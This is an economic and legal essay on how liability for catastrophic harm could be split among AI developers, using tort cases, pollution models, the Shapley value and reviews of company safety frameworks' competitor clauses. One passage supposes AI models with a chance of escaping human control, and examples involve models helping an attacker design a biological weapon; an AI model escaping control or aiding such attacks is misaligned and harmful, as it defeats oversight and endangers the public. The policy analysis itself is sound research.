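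- When one defect is enough, average harm is 80 ÷ 133⅓ = 0.60 per point. An extra point matters only in the one-third of cases where the other component is sound, so marginal harm is 0.30. The bill again moves by 0.45, which is now too much.

Those rates apply to a small change. Over the whole drop from 2/3 to 1/3, the bill falls by an average of 0.40 per percentage point when harm needs both defects and 0.50 when one defect is enough, which gives the savings of 13⅓ and 16⅔.

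The errors are equal and opposite because the risks add when the two versions of the example are combined, and the rule is exact when risks add. The combined expected harm is 120 when both makers are careless, 90 when one is careful and 60 when both are, so each careful maker removes 30. The amount the rule undercharges when harm needs both defects must therefore equal the amount it overcharges when one defect is enough.

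A court could correct the errors by departing from strict proportion. When harm requires both defects and one maker is careful, expected harm is 20. Guttel and Leshem calculate that, if care costs up to 15, the careful maker should pay 5 of this instead of 6⅔, and the careless maker 15 instead of 13⅓. When one defect is enough and care costs between 15 and 16⅔, the careless maker should pay less than its proportional share, 45 instead of 46⅔, and the careful maker should pay more, 25 instead of 23⅓.

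It would be hard to persuade a judge to reduce a maker's damages because it was careless. Guttel and Leshem see a conflict with fairness, since each maker controls the quality of its own component but not how defects combine to cause harm. A fair division would seem to depend only on how careful each maker was.

### Risks that add and risks that do not

Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) first analyzed a similar problem with pollution, in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*. As they summarize it in *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), two firms dump hazardous waste at one landfill, and each additional unit does more damage than the one before. The firms are strictly liable and split the damages in proportion to how much each dumped. When one firm dumps more, its rival pays part of the added damage, so both dump too much.

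*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which harm equals the square of total emissions. Two firms that emit 10 units each cause harm of 400, and each pays 200 if damages are split in proportion to emissions. If one firm increases its emissions to 15, harm rises by 225, to 625. That firm now pays three-fifths of the total, or 375, which is 175 more than before. Its rival's bill rises by the other 50, even though the rival's emissions haven't changed.

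Kornhauser and Revesz proposed a different split. If no firm exceeds the efficient level, they all pay equal amounts. If some do, those firms divide the whole loss equally and the others pay nothing. A firm at the efficient level would have a strong reason to stay there. But the court would have to calculate that level, and much of the appeal of a share rule is that it avoids this calculation.

Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, argue that all of these results depend on whether the risks add. The risks reinforce each other in the landfill, as they do when harm requires both defects. When one defect is enough, the risks overlap. Van Velthoven and van Wijck point out that Shavell's favorable conclusion about proportional damages comes from a model in which two injurers never both cause the accident, so the risks add by assumption.

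Some real risks do add up, as in the English mesothelioma cases that Van Velthoven and van Wijck discuss. Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos. A worker's risk rises in proportion to the amount of asbestos inhaled, but nobody can tell which employer's dust was responsible. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. This is proportional risk-share liability, and it suits these cases well. The Compensation Act 2006 then restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma, although an employer that pays can still recover money from the others.

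When the parties' risks do not simply sum, van Velthoven and van Wijck would charge each party for the harm its own carelessness adds, much as Miceli and Segerson proposed. If the risks overlap, those charges total less than the loss, so somebody, such as the state, has to cover the shortfall.

### Why negligence is different

All of these errors arise under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a maker that meets the required standard of care pays no damages, so the calculation is different.

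Suppose harm occurs only if both components are defective, and care costs each maker 9, so both should take care. Under strict liability with a proportional split, a maker whose partner is careful saves only 8⅓ by taking care too, so it doesn't. Suppose instead that the court applies negligence, requires care from both, and charges A 95 percent of the damages and B 5 percent if both are negligent. A would expect to pay 38, so it prefers to spend 9 on care. B would then owe the full 20 as the only negligent maker, so it takes care as well. The split doesn't affect the outcome because neither maker ends up paying a share.

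Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, proves this for any way of dividing the damages. If two injurers both preferred negligence to care, their combined spending on care and damages would have to be less than the cost of efficient care alone. That is impossible, because efficient care by definition minimizes the combined cost of care and harm. At least one injurer therefore takes efficient care, and the other does too because it would otherwise bear the whole loss alone.

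The proof assumes that the court sets the standard at exactly the efficient level and that a lone negligent injurer pays in full. Kornhauser and Revesz show that a negligence rule weakens incentives to take care if liability is several only, as it is for DES makers in California. The negligent firm then pays only its own share, and the victim cannot recover the rest from a firm that was not negligent. Golding himself finds that how damages are split can matter when the injurers know more than the court.

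Overlapping causes also create problems. Lando and Schweizer consider a rule under which an injurer pays only for harm that would not have happened without its negligence. If two people each carelessly light a fire big enough to burn down the same house, the house would have burned even if one of them had been careful, so neither pays. Each therefore has a reason to be careful only if they expect the other to be careful. American courts have often avoided this problem by holding both liable.

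A negligence rule can also produce too much care, according to Guttel, Procaccia and Winter in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*. In their example, two factories sit beside a lake. Pollution from either is enough to cause a loss of 10, and each factory can prevent its own pollution with a filter that costs 6. Two filters cost 12, so neither factory should install one. But once one factory has a filter, the other could prevent the whole loss for 6. A court that asks only whether it skipped a worthwhile precaution would find it negligent, so it installs a filter too. Guttel and colleagues add that no way of dividing the damages would fix this, because a factory with a filter pays no damages.

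For AI, the main difficulty is setting the standard of care. A court would have to decide how much testing, security or delay is efficient for each developer, and even specialists agree little about that. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide this, which is one reason to want it for catastrophes. The drawback is that the division of damages then affects how careful the developers are.

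### What the errors would be for AI developers

Guttel and Leshem do not write about AI, so the numbers below are not theirs. The example applies their reasoning to two equally risky AI developers whose failures are independent, and to a catastrophe that would cost $600 billion.

Suppose either developer's system could cause the catastrophe on its own, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. The probability that at least one fails is 1.99 percent, so expected harm is $11.94 billion and each developer's bill is $5.97 billion. If one developer halves its risk, expected harm falls to $8.97 billion and its share falls from half to a third, which makes its bill $2.99 billion. It saves $2.98 billion by preventing $2.97 billion of expected harm. The rule therefore charges a developer that doesn't halve its risk about $10 million, or a third of one percent, more than the extra harm expected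 from that choice.

The overcharge is substantial when each developer's risk is 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 75 percent, expected harm is $450 billion and each developer's bill is $225 billion. A developer that cuts its risk to 25 percent lowers expected harm to $375 billion and its own bill to $125 billion. It saves $100 billion by preventing $75 billion of harm, and its rival's bill rises by the $25 billion difference. The developer would therefore spend $90 billion on a measure worth only $75 billion.

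If the catastrophe requires failures in both systems, the rule undercharges instead. For example, an attacker might need one company's model to design a weapon and another company's model, which screens orders for dangerous materials, to miss an order for the ingredients. If each failure has a 50 percent chance, expected harm is $150 billion and each developer's bill is $75 billion. A developer that halves its risk reduces expected harm by $75 billion, but its bill falls by only $50 billion, to $25 billion.

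The table shows what happens when one developer halves its risk.

| Each developer's initial risk | One failure is enough: harm prevented | Developer saves | Two failures needed: harm prevented | Developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.97 billion | $2.98 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 10% | $27 billion | $28 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $75 billion | $100 billion | $75 billion | $50 billion |

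In dollars, the overcharge and the undercharge are the same size in each row, as they were for the component makers. But as a fraction of the harm prevented, the overcharge is almost zero at low risk, because two unlikely failures hardly ever coincide, while the undercharge is a third at every level of risk.

Adding a third developer makes both errors worse. Suppose each of the three has a 50 percent risk of failing. If any one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, a developer that halves its risk saves $77.5 billion in damages by preventing $37.5 billion of harm. If all three must fail, the developer saves less than half of the harm it prevents.

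The tiny overcharge at 1 percent depends on the assumption of independence more than any other figure in the table. If two models share a flaw, or if an attacker whom one developer turns away can use the other's model, the risks overlap much more than they would by chance. The overcharge can then be large even when a catastrophe is unlikely, and it is largest when one developer's risk is completely redundant.

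The undercharge matters more when failures are more likely than at the top of the table, where a double failure has a probability of one in 10,000. A failure that does no harm by itself may be fairly common, since neither developer has had a disaster to learn from. If each developer's failure has a 10 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and the expected harm is $6 billion. A developer that prevents half of that harm saves $2 billion in expected damages instead of $3 billion.

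## Two developers who could each cause the same catastrophe

In the component-maker examples, each maker's care always did some good. Now suppose that two developers, A and B, build AI systems that could cause the same catastrophe, and that removing either system alone would not change the danger. Each developer can argue that its own risk is redundant because its rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

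The claim can be true. Ben-Shahar distinguishes two senses in which an act can cause harm: the harm would not have happened without the act, or the act made the harm more likely. If B is going to build regardless, A's system doesn't cause the harm in either sense. But B can say the same about A, and if the law accepts both defenses, neither developer pays, as with the two fires that burned down one house.

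### Who should build, and who does

Suppose expected harm is 100 if one or both developers build, and zero if neither does. The table shows society's overall gain or loss when building is worth 30 to each developer, and when it is worth 120 to A and 40 to B.

| Who builds | Worth 30 to each | Worth 120 to A and 40 to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −70 | 20 |
| Only B | −70 | −60 |
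| Both | −40 | 60 |

When building is worth 30 to each developer, neither should build. A marginal charge, of the kind Miceli and Segerson proposed, covers only the harm that each developer adds. If both are building, neither adds any harm, because the other would cause the same catastrophe alone. Each therefore owes nothing and keeps its 30, so A has no reason to leave. Staying is even the right choice for society, because if A alone left, society would lose 30 and avoid no harm. Society gains only if both leave. The charge is correct at the margin, but it sustains an outcome that is 40 worse than if neither built, and the victims receive no compensation.

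A marginal charge can also sustain the better outcome, in which neither developer builds. If B stays out, A would owe 100 for building, so it stays out too. A builds only if it thinks B is more than 70 percent likely to build. Moving in sequence helped the component makers coordinate, but it makes things worse here. A builds first because it can foresee that B will follow. Once A has built, B can build without owing anything, and once both have built, A owes nothing either.

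Under proportional risk-share liability, two equally dangerous developers owe 50 each if both build, and a developer that builds alone owes 100. Building is worth only 30, so neither builds, whatever the other does, which is the right result.

Now suppose building is worth 120 to A and 40 to B. Both should build, since B adds 40 of value and no harm. Under a marginal charge, both build. Under equal shares, B would owe 50 for something worth 40, so it stays out. A then builds alone, pays 100 and keeps 20, so society gains 20 instead of 60.

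Equal shares can stop developers who should build, while a marginal charge can let both build when neither should. When risk is fully redundant, both should build if the values of building to each add up to more than 100, and otherwise neither should. Under equal shares, both build only if building is worth at least 50 to each, and one builds alone only if it is worth at least 100 to that developer. The combined value is at least 100 in either case, so equal shares never lead to building that should not happen.

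Society loses 40 from either mistake in this example, but the largest possible losses differ. Society can never lose more than 50 under equal shares if the developers coordinate on building whenever both would gain from it. Under a marginal charge, it can lose almost 100 when building is worth almost nothing to either developer. These figures count a developer's gain as society's gain, although part of what a developer gains by finishing first comes at its rival's expense.

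Side deals between the developers make equal shares work better and a marginal charge work worse. Under equal shares, A's bill falls from 100 to 50 if B joins it, so in the second case A would willingly pay B 10 or more to build, which fixes the problem. Because the two bills add up to the whole harm, a deal that benefits the developers as a pair also benefits society. Under a marginal charge, A's bill falls from 100 to zero when B joins, so the pair can escape all liability by building together. Equal shares have a milder version of this flaw if B has no money, because B's joining still halves what A owes and the victims can't collect the other half.

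### Floods and rivals

Ignoring harm that would have happened anyway makes sense when the other cause is a force of nature. In *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), which Ben-Shahar discusses, the defendant had not protected adequately against floods, but the flood that came was so severe that even proper measures would have failed. Ben-Shahar explains that when deciding how much flood protection is worth having, one should count only the moderate floods it could stop.

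Unlike a flood, a rival developer is subject to the same liability rule and responds to it. A court that treats the rival's conduct as fixed ignores the effect that liability should have on that conduct.

### When one developer's care does nothing by itself

The same trap can catch developers already in the industry when they decide how careful to be. Suppose an attacker wants help building a biological weapon and will use whichever of two models has the weaker safeguards. Expected harm is 100. Each developer can install a filter that would halve the danger from its own model. If only developer A installs one, the attacker uses developer B's model and expected harm stays at 100. If both do, it falls to 50.

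Suppose a filter costs 15. Two filters would cost 30 and prevent 50 of harm, so both developers should install one. Under a marginal charge, neither developer saves anything by installing a filter while the other has none, because one filter alone prevents no harm. Both can therefore remain without filters indefinitely.

Under the share rule, installing a filter lowers A's share of the risk from a half to a third, and its bill from 50 to 33⅓. The saving of 16⅔ exceeds the cost of the filter, so A installs it even though the filter alone prevents no harm. B now owes 66⅔. It can cut that to 25 by installing a filter too, so it does.

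Here, the overcharge that led some component makers to take too much care can get a developer to install a filter without waiting for the other. But if a filter costs 20, A would save only 16⅔ by going first, so it might wait for B even though two filters are still worth having. If a filter costs 30, two are not worth having, but developers that already have them would keep them, because removing one would add 41⅔ to the bill.

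### A catastrophe that comes sooner

Two systems would rarely cause the same catastrophe on the same day, so a developer whose risk is otherwise redundant may still bring the harm forward. Suppose A's system would cause it now and B's would cause it a year from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss of 100 next year is equivalent to a loss of 95.2 today, so A's marginal harm is 4.8. If building is worth 30 to A, a charge equal to that marginal harm won't stop A from building. The charge would exceed 30 only if A brought the catastrophe forward by more than about seven years.

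The answer is similar without discounting lives, which many people object to. Imagine a pandemic that kills a million people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, destroying 40 million years of life. If a rival's system would have caused the same pandemic a year later, the first developer made each victim die one year earlier. That is a loss of one million years, or 2.5 percent of the total.

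Both calculations assume that nobody would use the extra year to prevent the catastrophe. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody would, A's marginal harm rises from 4.8 to 14.3. At 27 percent, it reaches 30, and a marginal charge is enough to make A stay out. So most of the harm from hastening a catastrophe could come from losing the chance to prevent it, and a court would find that chance very hard to estimate afterward.

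A share rule avoids the estimate by ignoring time. If the court considers only how dangerous each system was, A and B owe 50 each. That is about ten times A's marginal harm of 4.8, and B added no harm because its catastrophe never happened. If building is worth 30 to each developer, the bills still lead to the right decision, for the same reason as before.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists have a standard way to split a joint cost, called the Shapley value. To calculate it, we suppose that the developers arrive one at a time and that each pays for the harm it adds. Each developer's share is its average payment over every possible order of arrival. In the building example, the first developer to arrive adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each owes 50. With three developers, each would owe 33⅓.

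When risks are equal and fully redundant, the Shapley value is the same as an equal split. It stops both developers from building when building is worth 30 to each, and it wrongly stops B when building is worth 40 to B and 120 to A.

Charges based on the Shapley value differ from proportional shares when the developers' risks differ. With two developers, each one's charge is the average of the harm it would cause alone and the harm it adds to its rival's. Suppose only B has installed a filter, so that A's model alone would create expected harm of 100, B's alone would create 50, and both together would create 100.

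| | A (no filter) | B (filter) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginal charge** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Proportional shares** | 66⅔ | 33⅓ | 100 |
| **Shapley value** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

In this example, the Shapley value does better than proportional shares. The first developer to install a filter cuts its bill from 50 to 25. Two filters are worth having if they cost up to 25 each, and below that cost each developer installs one without waiting for the other.

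That result doesn't carry over to the component makers, whose savings are further from the harm they prevent under the Shapley value than under proportional shares. Where one defective component is enough to cause harm, a maker that takes care while its partner does not prevents 10 of expected harm, but it saves 20 under the Shapley value and 16⅔ under proportional shares. Where harm needs both defects, the same care prevents 20, but the maker saves only 10 under the Shapley value and 13⅓ under proportional shares.

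Ben-Shahar finds the Shapley value intuitively appealing as a way to define each party's contribution, but he notes that it is calculated without considering how the split will affect anyone's care. A court would also need more information to use it. With five developers, the court would need the expected harm from each of the 31 possible combinations of developers, whereas it would need only five risks to divide damages in proportion to risk.

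### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

The redundancy argument, which a defendant might try in court, also appears in the voluntary safety frameworks that large AI developers publish. These frameworks describe the dangers a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen of them in October 2025 in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. In at least six, the company considers marginal risk relative to its competitors, meaning how much its model adds to the danger from models that rivals have already released.

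Meta's February 2025 framework comes closest to a pure marginal charge. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies each released a model that could cause the same catastrophe, neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

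Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model adds to the tools already available, which might include rivals' models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it kept the option of securing a model less strongly if the model is no more capable than public models that have weaker protection.

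OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, announces the adjustment, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. The last condition is still a real constraint, because a company that respects it cannot set a new lowest standard for others to follow.

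In May 2026, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a broader clause, which it kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then also press the US government to regulate.

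In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around what it calls a collective action problem. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safety and delay as needed until it does.

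The policy also has a procedure for the redundancy argument. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

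GovAI researchers Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if others had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

In the filter example, two filters and no filters are both stable outcomes under a marginal charge, so the result depends on where the developers start. They can all stay safe if each keeps its filter until a rival removes one, but they can all stay exposed if each waits for its rivals to install one. Anthropic would answer that a developer can't maintain the safe outcome alone. That is true, but it means the new policy describes the problem better than it solves it.

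A share rule would penalize a company for using a competitor clause. Suppose A has a filter and B does not, and A removes its filter because the attacker would use B's model anyway. Expected harm stays at 100, but A's bill rises from 33⅓ to 50. Under a marginal charge, A's bill would stay at zero.

Existing law might also penalize the company. Williams and colleagues observe that a company that once recognized a risk and installed safeguards would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. They also compare redundant AI risks to a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

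### Is marginal risk a bad standard?

Williams and colleagues object to using rivals' models as the baseline for marginal risk, and many of their objections amount to the claim that AI risks are less redundant than companies assume. They do not object to marginal risk in general, which is easier to measure than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for calculating their probability.

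A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards and may simply use the most famous one. Switching to another model may be difficult, especially if it means running an open model on one's own computers. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, depends on how many people are exposed, so a second careless company adds new victims. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the second roughly doubles the risk.

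A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well protected. This can be hard to judge even for its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to resolve such doubts in its own favor.

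Even if risk could be measured perfectly, small additions would still accumulate. Suppose each company regards an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk as negligible. Five companies that each release four models a year could then add two percentage points a year, even though no single decision looked unreasonable. If the catastrophe would cause $600 billion in losses, those two points amount to $12 billion of expected harm. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one defector prompts the others to lower their safeguards at once.

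The usual alternative is an absolute limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which draws on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, recommends that each developer define the maximum risk it will accept. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The nearest precedent for the AI companies' approach is in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

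Anthropic replies that an absolute limit can backfire if only one company observes it. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Safeguards can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A company has some reason to question whether that expense is worthwhile if an attacker can use another developer's model instead.

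Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped a commitment to pause, but they came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. They argue that the old escape clause would have given the company an incentive to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new disclosure rules don't remove that incentive, but they make it harder for the company to act on it quietly.

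Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, by developing safety methods and setting an example for other companies. If so, its marginal contribution to risk is negative, and a charge based on that contribution would pay it to build. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race. A calculation that holds rivals' conduct fixed leaves out Anthropic's influence on them, so it can neither confirm nor refute Amodei's claim.

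The two sides are partly answering different questions. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company whose decision won't change what anyone else does, but not for a rule that every company will follow, because each company would then excuse itself by pointing to others that make the same excuse. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent those risks, but the industry as a whole could, and so could a court that can charge all of its members.

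A developer can be much less cautious on its own than it recommends developers be in general. In November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

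## A developer that slows down while its rivals continue

Under a share rule, a developer that takes more care still has to pay if a rival's system causes the catastrophe. Care therefore seems futile, especially in a race, where a developer that slows down falls behind and then helps pay for the damage its rivals do. Guttel and colleagues describe the intuition behind this objection, which is that each party gains less from preventing harm as more parties share liability.

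In the running example, three developers each create one percentage point of risk of a $600 billion loss. If developer A halves its risk, total risk falls to 2.5 percent, and a rival's system would cause four out of five possible catastrophes. A pays $120 billion in each of those cases, even though its own system did not cause the harm, but it would have paid $200 billion without the reduction. The table splits A's expected payments by whose system causes the catastrophe.

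| | A's own system | A rival's system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before A halves its risk** | $2 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| **After** | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $3 billion |
| **Saving** | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $3 billion |

More than half of A's saving comes from catastrophes that its system does not cause. If the court excused A from paying in those cases and changed nothing else, A would save only $1.4 billion by preventing $3 billion of harm. A does not pay too much overall, because its rivals pay for most of the damage from A's catastrophes while A helps pay for theirs. If investigators could always find the responsible system, A's expected bill would also be $3 billion, from a 0.5 percent chance of owing the whole $600 billion.

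### If the share stays the same

The objection is correct if A's share stays the same when its risk falls. With a fixed one-third share, A saves only $1 billion by halving its risk, and it might lose even that if its rivals respond by moving faster. If each rival's risk rises from 1 to 1.25 points, the increase cancels A's entire reduction.

| | Total expected harm | A's bill, share follows current risk | A's bill, share fixed at one-third |
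|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody changes** | $18 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| **A halves its risk** | $15 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| **A halves its risk and rivals replace it** | $18 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| **A halves its risk and rivals double theirs** | $27 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

With a fixed share, A saves nothing if its rivals add as much risk as it removes. If the rivals double their risk, A pays 50% more than before, even though it has halved its own risk. With a share that follows current risk, A pays $3 billion whatever the rivals do. Paying for a rival's catastrophe therefore doesn't weaken A's incentive to take care, as long as A's share falls with its risk.

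The current-risk bill does not change because it equals A's own risk multiplied by the average harm per point of risk, and in this example every point does the same harm. Even if some points did more harm than others, A would owe half its old bill under full replacement, provided that expected harm depends only on total risk. Full replacement returns total risk to its original level, so the average harm per point returns to its original level too.

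A is rewarded with $3 billion even though its care has made nobody safer, but its rivals pay for the risk they added. Each owes $1.5 billion more than before, so it would speed up only if doing so were worth at least that much to it. With fixed shares, a rival that adds a quarter of a point of risk raises expected harm by $1.5 billion but its own bill by only $0.5 billion. Fixed shares therefore make it cheap for rivals to replace the risk A removes, as well as making A's care unrewarding.

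Even correct charges would not always stop rivals from doing harm by speeding up when one developer slows down, because part of what a rival gains by speeding up comes at other developers' expense. How much of the avoided risk rivals would add back depends on the race, including how they respond to one developer's restraint.

### When a share would lag behind risk

A court is unlikely to fix the shares permanently at a third each, but the wrong measure could have a similar effect by responding late when a developer slows down. If the court used shares of past sales, as in the DES cases, a slower developer's share would fall only after it had lost customers. A court might also average risk over several years, because one year's figure is hard to estimate, and the developer's share would then fall only gradually.

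A short lag in measuring risk can delay a developer's savings from being careful without reducing their total. Suppose that the 3 percent risk recurs every year and the court averages each developer's risk over the latest three years. A halves its risk for one year, then returns to its usual level. It saves about $1.6 billion in that year and $0.7 billion in each of the next two, because the careful year still lowers its average. The total is $3 billion, exactly the harm it prevented.

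The averaging delays the reward without shrinking it. The delay matters if A discounts the future heavily, expects the race to be over within a year or two, or thinks the catastrophe may come first.

A share based on everything a developer has ever done is much worse. If the three developers have been equally active for ten years but A halved its risk in the tenth, A's share falls only from 33.3 to 32.2 percent. A saves $1.2 billion that year and would need another 16 years to recover the rest of the $3 billion. This measure also undercharges newcomers. A fourth developer that entered in the eleventh year with one point of risk would add $6 billion of expected harm but owe less than $1 billion.

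Models that a developer has already released are different, because the risk itself may persist. Suppose that 0.6 of A's one point of risk comes from model weights that anyone can already download, and 0.4 comes from systems it is still developing. If A stops development, expected harm and its current-risk bill both fall by $2.4 billion, leaving a bill of $3.6 billion. A can no longer reduce the rest, but the prospect of that bill gave it a reason not to release the weights. If A had offered the older model only through its own interface, it could withdraw that model as well and owe nothing.

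A court that wants to reward a developer for slowing down should ask how dangerous its systems were when the catastrophe happened, including old systems still in use. Revenue, computing power and the number of models released are easier to measure, but a developer can make its systems much safer without changing any of these measures.

### When the bill drives a developer out

In *Joint liability in torts* (1991), Miceli and Segerson distinguish marginal efficiency, which concerns how a party's bill changes with the care it takes, from infra-marginal efficiency, which concerns the size of the bill. They proposed charging each party for the harm it adds, which according to Kornhauser and Revesz achieves both.

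A fixed share can overcharge a careful developer, even one that never considers changing its level of care. Suppose A has halved its risk and its work is worth $4 billion. Its presence adds $3 billion of expected harm, so it should stay in business. It would stay under a current-risk share, which charges it $3 billion, but leave under a fixed third, which charges it $5 billion.

A rival that still creates a full point of risk adds $6 billion of harm, so it should leave if its work is worth only $5.5 billion. But under equal fixed shares it owes $5 billion, so it stays, at least until A has left and the remaining two developers owe $6 billion each.

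That assumes a developer can escape its share by leaving. If the share depends on past sales, A would still owe a third of the remaining $12 billion after shutting down. Leaving would then save it only $1 billion, so it might continue with work worth $2 billion that causes $3 billion of harm. A fixed share can therefore lead a developer to leave when it should stay, or the reverse.

Charging developers by their share of current risk can also raise a developer's bill because of what its rivals do, when risks reinforce each other. Suppose expected harm rises with the square of total risk, from $18 billion at three points to $50 billion at five. If A stays at one point while its two rivals each go from one point to two, A's bill rises from $6 billion to $10 billion.

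A's bill is too small. Without A, total risk would be four points and expected harm would be $32 billion, so A adds $18 billion of expected harm. A's system hasn't changed, but it has become more dangerous because its rivals' systems have become more dangerous. Miceli and Segerson's rule would charge A the full $18 billion.

### Charging every developer for the whole excess

A current-risk share works only if the court can see that A's risk has fallen. Environmental economists have studied what to do in a similar case, where an agency can measure how polluted a river is but often cannot tell how much came from each farm.

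Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed basing every farm's payment on total pollution. Each farm pays a tax on the whole excess if pollution is above a target, and receives a subsidy for the whole improvement if it is below. A farm that prevents a dollar of damage therefore saves a dollar, and no farm can benefit by leaving the work to its neighbors. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, calls a charge on total emissions an ambient tax.

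Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, turned this into a liability rule without the subsidies. Each firm pays for all harm above the efficient level, whoever caused it. In one of their examples, factories can each prevent 50 of harm at a cost of 25. If five factories split liability for the harm equally, a factory that acts saves only 10, so none does. If each is liable for the whole excess, a factory that acts saves 50, so they all act, the excess disappears, and none of them owes damages.

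Suppose each of the three AI developers can halve its risk for $2 billion. All three should do it, which would cut expected harm from $18 billion to $9 billion. A regulator estimates the total risk and charges every developer the whole amount above $9 billion, so each owes $9 billion if nobody acts. A developer that halves its risk lowers its charge by $3 billion, even if the regulator cannot tell which developer did it. If each developer were charged only a fixed third, halving its risk would save it $1 billion, less than the $2 billion cost, so it would not act.

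Cooter and Porat think their rule is practical if the authorities can measure total harm and calculate its efficient level, and if there are not too many injurers. A handful of AI developers would meet the last condition. Cooter and Porat also accept that the share rule, which divides the harm among injurers, may work well if a court can verify how careful each one was, so their own rule is most useful where the share rule would fail.

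#### Over-collection

Each developer pays for the whole excess, so the authorities collect it several times over. If only A halves its risk, the excess is $6 billion and each of the three developers owes that full amount, including A, which has done everything the regulator could ask. If the rivals then add as much risk as A removed, A owes $9 billion, the same as if it had never reduced its risk. Under a current-risk share, A would owe $3 billion in both cases.

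Cooter and Porat acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but reply that rational firms will meet the target, so no one will have to carry out the threat. That reply is least convincing in a race, where the worry is that a rival will not slow down. Punishing a careful developer for its rival's refusal to slow down might also make the careful developer less willing to stay in the industry.

Eliminating the bills is also harder for a catastrophe than for a polluted river. An agency can test the water every month, but a court sees either no loss or a loss of $600 billion. If the court subtracts the $9 billion loss expected at the efficient level of risk, each developer owes $591 billion after a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. Three developers that had all halved their risk would each still have an expected bill of almost $9 billion, three times the expected harm that each adds.

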